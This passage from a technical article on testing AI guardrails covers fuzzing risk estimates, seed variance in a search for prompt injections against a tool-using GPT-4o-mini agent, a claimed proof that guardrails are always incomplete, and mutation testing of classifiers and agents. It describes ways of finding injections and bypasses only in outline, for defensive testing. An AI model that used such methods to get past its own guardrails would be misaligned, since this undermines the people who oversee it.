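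Böhme's 2018 experiments, which ran AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, found that the estimates were nonetheless reasonably accurate and improved as the runs went on. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially understate the risk when there is feedback. A tester who stops once the estimate looks acceptable might need a run orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators that correct for this underestimate.

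The estimate can also be too high when a tester counts individual blocks of code instead of whole paths. One input may reach a long stretch of new code, and every block in that stretch has then occurred exactly once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth input raises the number of such blocks from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes $1{,}021 / 100 = 10.21$, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such block. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's.

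It is still unclear when a tester can trust such estimates for a fuzzer with feedback. One proposal is to wait until the number of code elements reached exactly once has fallen to the number reached exactly twice. After 24 hours, Böhme's libjpeg-turbo run still had 95 paths reached exactly once and 42 reached exactly twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues have published a plan to test whether estimates of the maximum reachable coverage become reliable when the two counts are equal (*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, 2026), but they have not yet published results.

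### Why one run is not enough

Fuzzers make random choices, so two runs with the same settings can produce very different results. Klees and colleagues compared AFL with a variant, AFLFast, on a program called nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. But over 30 runs each, AFLFast had the higher median, about 1,250 to AFL's 400. Nearly three-fifths of the 32 papers they reviewed seem to have compared single runs.

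Stopping early can be just as misleading. On an image converter, AFL had found no crashes after 13 hours but 39 crashing inputs by the end of 24. Klees and colleagues recommend running each fuzzer many times, for at least 24 hours and from several sets of starting files, and using a statistical test to check whether a difference between fuzzers could be due to chance.

The same problem affects tests of AI systems. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) searched for prompt injections that worked on an agent built from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could use simulated tools such as email and a file system. The researchers adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves each new state it reaches and explores further from there, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer saves inputs.

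They compared two ways of deciding whether a state was new. One was based only on the names of the tools the agent had used, and the other also on the details of each action and the recent messages. They ran each with five random seeds, which here are numbers that start the random number generator, not sample inputs. The table shows how many suspicious episodes each run found.

| Random seed | Tool names only | Full details |
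| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The eightfold spread that Bhatt and colleagues report between seeds is actually the difference between the two methods at seed 42, where the full-detail method found 16 episodes and the other found 2. Between seeds, the full-detail method's results ranged from 0 to 16, so there is no meaningful ratio. Their main point still holds, because a tester who used only seed 42 would conclude that full details work far better, while one who used only seed 123 would conclude that there was nothing to find. Without seed 42, both methods average exactly 1.75 episodes.

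They suggest that averages settle after three or four seeds, but note that they tried only one order. In the reverse order, the full-detail average is 1.75 after four seeds and rises to 4.6 with the fifth. Five runs are too few when one can contribute 16 of the 23 findings. Most of their other experiments used only seed 42, so those comparisons are even less certain.

Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70–90% of the findings were false positives. In another run with full details and seed 42, none of the 16 findings was a verified attack. The number of suspicious episodes can therefore vary a lot between runs even if the number of real failures stays the same.

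### Vassilev's argument that guardrails are always incomplete

Better statistics can narrow the uncertainty about a guardrail, but some researchers argue that no fixed guardrail can be complete. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a proof based on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev is a scientist, announced the proof in June 2026 after a journal published it. According to the announcement, there will always be a prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules.

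The proof starts with a policy that forbids infinitely many prompts and a checker, which is a program that accepts a statement only if given a valid proof of that statement. For a large number $n$, the proof uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.

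A program could go through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some prompt, and then output that prompt. The program contains the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits (20 bits if $n$ is a million), and a fixed amount of other code. For a large enough $n$, the whole program is shorter than $n$ bits. If it ever output a prompt, the statement would be false for that prompt, even though the checker had just accepted a proof of it. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, even for prompts where it is true.

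This shows that some truths about forbidden prompts are unprovable, but those truths concern the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt. A guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt is forbidden, which doesn't require finding that length. Suppose a policy forbids every message that contains the digit 7. The set of forbidden messages is infinite, so the proof applies, yet one line of code enforces the policy perfectly. The proof also appears to assume that a program can recognise forbidden prompts, since its search has to go through them.

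Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompts will evade any policy therefore depends on assumptions about real policies and real language as well as on the theorem. He supports these assumptions by pointing out that harmfulness depends on meaning, that the same sentence can be an innocent question or a request for help with a crime, and that people can word a request in practically endless ways. These are good empirical reasons to expect that a fixed set of rules will miss something, but they don't amount to a mathematical proof.

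Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of a message. The number of possible messages is then finite, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each one. In practice nobody could build that table, and Vassilev notes that no organisation has the resources to test every message within the limit.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result that applies more directly to guardrails. If a guardrail decides whether an AI agent may run a program, and programs count as dangerous because of what they do, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones, so an operator can still trade missed attacks against false alarms, as when choosing a threshold. The result also relies on a program's behaviour having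 an exact definition, which the harmfulness of a text does not.

Even if every guardrail has gaps, it matters how hard they are to find. A guardrail that fails on one in ten attacks is weaker than one that fails only after months of expert work, though both are incomplete. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding the failures. Based on the proof, NIST advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrail when they find one, and limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than attackers have. The evidence from Anthropic's bounties supports this advice even without the proof. Following it creates extra work for testers, because each update changes the program under test. If 3,000 randomly drawn inputs caused no failures in the old version, that puts no limit on the failure rate of the new one.

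## Mutation testing measures the tests, not the classifier

An update that fixes one problem in a guardrail can introduce another. A developer might add a pattern and accidentally delete the one next to it, or raise the threshold to reduce false alarms but let more attacks through. Mutation testing checks whether a team's tests would catch such mistakes.

Mutation testing alters the program rather than its inputs. The name is confusing because people also use "mutation" for the random changes a fuzzer makes to inputs. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, for example, calls its seven ways of rewriting a prompt "mutation operators".

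### One small fault at a time

A mutation testing tool works through these steps:

1. Run the tests on the original program, and set aside any that fail.
2. Copy the program and make one small fault in the copy, such as `!=` in place of `==`. The faulty copy is called a mutant.
3. Run the tests on the mutant. If at least one fails, the tests have detected the fault.
4. Discard the mutant and start again with a different fault.

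The result is a score:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{faults detected}}{\text{faults made} - \text{faults without effect}}$$

Suppose a tool introduces 40 faults into a program, 4 of them have no effect on its behaviour, and the tests detect 27. Leaving those 4 out, the score is 27/36, or 75%. The nine undetected faults are more useful to a developer than the score, because each is a change to a specific line that no test would catch.

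*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) gives an example of a fault that has no effect. A loop counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10. If a mutation tool changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the loop still stops at 10, so no test can detect the change.

No algorithm can identify every fault of this kind, so someone has to inspect the undetected ones by hand. Researchers have also tried using language models for this, as in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). Large studies often assume that any fault the full test suite misses has no effect. In the example above, this would exclude all 13 undetected faults and raise the score to 27/27, or 100%. This shortcut makes sense for comparing parts of a test suite with the whole, but it is useless for judging the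 whole suite.

### Deliberate faults in the toy guardrail

Six inputs were enough to cover all ten branch outcomes of the toy guardrail. Suppose two teams both test it with those inputs, so each has 100% branch coverage. Team A's tests check only that the guardrail returns a verdict without crashing, while Team B's check that each verdict is correct.

| Deliberate fault | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
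| Delete rule 2 | Undetected | Detected, unless a later check also blocks the text |
| Reverse the threshold comparison, so that low scores lead to a block | Undetected | Detected |
| Raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 | Undetected | Undetected, unless a test text scores between the two |

Team A's tests detect nothing because they run every rule but never check the result. Jiang and colleagues found that the same weakness explained a quarter of the missed bugs they examined in language-model libraries.

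Team B can also miss the deleted rule. A blunt injection that matches rule 2 will probably get a high score from the model too, so the guardrail still blocks it and the test still passes. The team needs a text that only rule 2 blocks, or a test that also checks which rule was responsible.

Changes to the threshold are harder to catch. If the test texts score 0.001 and 1.000, like Meta's two examples, a developer could move the threshold almost anywhere between them without a test failing. Team B could add a test that the guardrail blocks a message scoring about 0.55. They could look for a text with that score or replace the model with a dummy that returns 0.55.

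### Coverage, mutation scores and real faults

Mutation testing assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code, and that tests sensitive enough to detect small faults will detect most larger ones. Researchers have tested the second assumption and compared mutation scores with code coverage.

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the test suites of five large Java programs. They measured each set's coverage and the share of deliberate faults it detected. The two were closely related, but mainly because larger sets scored higher on both. Among sets of the same size, the correlation was low to moderate. For the date library Joda Time it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, though for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly more informative than line coverage.

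Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but shouldn't be a target. But they measured test effectiveness with mutants, so their study can't show whether mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults.

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, it compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed the fault, which gave 480 pairs. Adding the test increased line coverage in 46% of the pairs and the mutation score in 75%. The mutation score still rose in 59% of the 258 pairs where the added test covered no new lines.

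The signal was weak, though. When coverage stayed the same, the new test detected only two more mutants on average. For 95 of the 357 faults, the test that exposed the fault detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues think better tools could imitate 32 of these faults. Twelve of the 32 involved missing statements such as `return`, which Java tools usually couldn't delete. Guardrail rules often use such a statement to block a message, so a tester should check that the tool can delete it.

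The remaining 63 faults had no obvious small equivalent. Most were incorrect algorithms that the developers had to rewrite or modify. Four were numerical errors. This group includes mishandled "not a number" values, which can make a guardrail let a text through.

In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found only a weak link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults among test sets of equal size, which seemed to contradict Just and colleagues. *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that comparing sets of equal size would hide even a strong link. For one fault in the Closure compiler, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it, so a random tenth of the tests includes at least one of them 91% of the time. When nearly every set detects the fault, the correlation between detection and any other measure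 can't be large, and here it can be at most about 0.56.

That limit applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't affect the 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured a percentage. But Chen and colleagues also object that developers don't choose a number of tests and then pick them at random, and that objection does apply to the 2014 study.

In their own simulation with 231 real faults, they added tests one at a time to increase either coverage or the mutation score. Until the tests reached full coverage, choosing them by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants. The best strategy was to use coverage first and then switch to mutants. For a guardrail, this means first finding any decoder that no test has run, then checking whether the tests would detect a shifted threshold.

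Language models now often write the tests, which makes the second step more important. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) compares tests that ten model configurations wrote for 100 Python classes, using four prompts. Coverage was at or near its maximum for every combination of configuration and prompt, so it couldn't show which tests were better, but mutation scores still differed.

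Language models can also write faults that are more likely to expose serious gaps in the tests. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) reports that only about 4–6% of the faults made by mutmut, a Python tool, exposed such a gap. With one prompt and on one set of problems, 12% of the faults written by Gemini 3.1 Pro did, rising to 88% when the model could also read the tests.

### Faults in a trained model

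Changing the code around a classifier doesn't test whether the team would notice a badly trained model. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, therefore make faults in three other places:

| Where the fault is | Examples | New training needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Wrong labels, missing or duplicated examples | Yes |
| Training program | A missing or additional layer | Yes |
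| Trained model | Random changes to weights, a disabled neuron | No |

For a safety classifier, a fault in the training data could be a batch of injections with the label "benign".

The ordinary score is too generous for such mutants, because a large test set nearly always includes an input whose result changes. Ma and colleagues count classes instead, which for a digit classifier are the ten digits. A class counts as detected if the mutant misclassifies at least one test input that the original model correctly put in that class. For a set of mutants $M$ and a set of classes $C$, the score is

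$$\frac{\sum_{m \in M} \text{number of classes detected in } m}{|M| \times |C|}.$$

This helps less with a safety classifier that has only two classes, because one changed verdict on a harmful text and one on a harmless text would give a test set of 10,000 texts the maximum score for a mutant.

Ma and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers by comparing evenly mixed test sets with sets of the same size that came mostly from one class. The mixed sets always scored higher, as expected, but a score that counts classes is bound to be higher for sets that represent all of them well.

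Training is also partly random, for example in the starting weights, so training the same model twice on the same data can produce two versions that classify some inputs differently. When a verdict changes, the deliberate fault may therefore not be the cause.

*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) solves this by training the original model and the mutant 20 times each, then comparing the two sets of accuracy figures. It counts the fault as detected only if the difference is statistically significant ($p < 0.05$) and at least half a standard deviation.

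Suppose the 20 original models average 97.0% accuracy on 10,000 test texts, and accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points among both the originals and the mutants. A mutant that averages 96.8% counts as detected, since the difference is a full standard deviation. Now suppose a mutant misses all ten examples of one rare attack in the test set, which lowers its accuracy to 96.9%. With 20 runs each, a difference that small could easily be due to chance ($p \approx 0.12$), so the fault goes undetected, even though an attacker who knew about it would succeed every time. A tester would need to measure accuracy separately for each type of attack to notice the problem.

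DeepCrime also varies the size of a fault and compares the test set with the training data, which should be especially sensitive to changes in the model. In Humbatova and colleagues' example, the fault is the deletion of training examples. It can be detected with the training data once 5% of the examples are deleted, but with the test set only at 25%. Deletions go up to 99%, so the test set detects the fault over a range of 74 percentage points and the training data over a range of 94. The test set's score is therefore 0.74/0.94, or 79%.

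DeepCrime based its faults on mistakes that developers had reported or described in interviews. The paper tested this method by reducing a set of 10,000 images of digits to the 4,813 on which the classifier was fully confident. The DeepCrime score fell from 100% to 12%, while the score from DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that alters trained models directly, fell only from 5.9% to 5.1%. Easy images reveal few of DeepCrime's faults for the same reason that Team B's texts miss the shifted threshold. A test set of friendly greetings and blunt injections would probably have the same weakness.

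The DeepCrime experiments needed 13,400 training runs for five fairly small systems. Altering a trained model takes much less computation, and *MuFF* (2025) describes a tool that makes mutants this way about 61 times as fast as DeepCrime. But *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared both kinds of mutant with real faults and found that the ones made before training were consistently more realistic. *TensorMutation* (2026) tries to combine speed and realism by learning weight changes that imitate the effects of DeepCrime's faults.

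### Language models and agents

Researchers have begun to use faults specific to language models. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) defines 29 kinds of fault in attention, the mechanism by which these models relate tokens to one another. One is a missing scaling step that leaves all the dimensions unchanged, much like the MBart bug. The paper uses these faults to build a collection of faulty models for testing diagnostic tools, rather than to score a team's tests.

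A tester can also alter an AI agent's instructions. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes faults in an agent's prompts, tools, models and context, including one that removes a randomly chosen instruction. Some guardrails use a language model that follows a written policy, and removing a line of that policy would be much like deleting a rule.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants by introducing 14 kinds of fault into ten systems in which several agents share work and tools. Because an agent can behave differently each time it runs, they ran each test three times and took the majority result. The baseline test suites were worst at detecting the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on using a certain tool, and caught 19–28% of these faults. This makes sense because an agent that has lost a restriction can still complete its ordinary tasks.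 A guardrail that has lost a rule likewise still handles ordinary messages correctly, so tests with ordinary messages won't detect the loss.

### Bernstein's gates

Bernstein, a software project for running AI agents, applies mutation testing to several high-risk modules. Its *Testing & CI Hardening Reference* describes an automatic check on proposed changes that uses mutmut to calculate a separate score for each module. The modules include the code that claims tasks, a tamper-evident audit log, the program that verifies the log, and a parser. None of the modules it names is a safety classifier.

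Separate scores for each module matter because an overall score can hide a weak one. Suppose a guardrail's tests detect 171 of 180 faults in its parsers but only 10 of 20 in its rules. The overall score is 90.5%, although half the faults in the rules go undetected.

If a fault survives, Bernstein asks the developer to add a test that detects it or to document why no test can. Testing all the modules takes about an hour. Developers can still merge a change that fails the gate while the team works out suitable thresholds. *An Industrial Application of Mutation Testing* concludes from experience with large-scale software development that detecting every fault is neither practical nor desirable, so a sensible threshold is below 100%.

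A guardrail team could set up similar gates for its parsers, its rules and the code that acts on the score. The trained model would need a different method, because mutmut changes source code rather than weights.

### When the original verdict is wrong

Mutation testing treats the original program as correct. The tests must pass on it, and a fault counts as detected when at least one of them fails on the mutant. The mutation score therefore does not account for semantic bypasses that already work on the original guardrail.

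Tests can get a high mutation score even if they enforce wrong verdicts. Suppose a team records the guardrail's current verdicts on 1,000 varied texts and uses them as the expected results. These tests will fail after almost any change to the rules or the threshold, so their mutation score will be high. The score will be just as high if 100 of the recorded verdicts are wrong, and the tests will then fail when someone fixes the guardrail's mistakes.

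A mutation testing tool can simulate a forgotten rule by deleting one, but only if someone has already written that rule. Its small changes to existing code can't represent an attack that nobody has thought of. A high score is therefore good evidence that the tests would catch a regression (a change that breaks something that used to work), but not evidence that the guardrail would stop a new attack.

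Mutation testing is still useful after someone has found an attack. A team that updates its guardrail after a new attack, as NIST advises, will normally add a rule and a test for it. Mutation testing can then confirm that the test would fail if a later update removed the rule. The team needs another method, such as a bounty or an adaptive evaluation, to find the attack.
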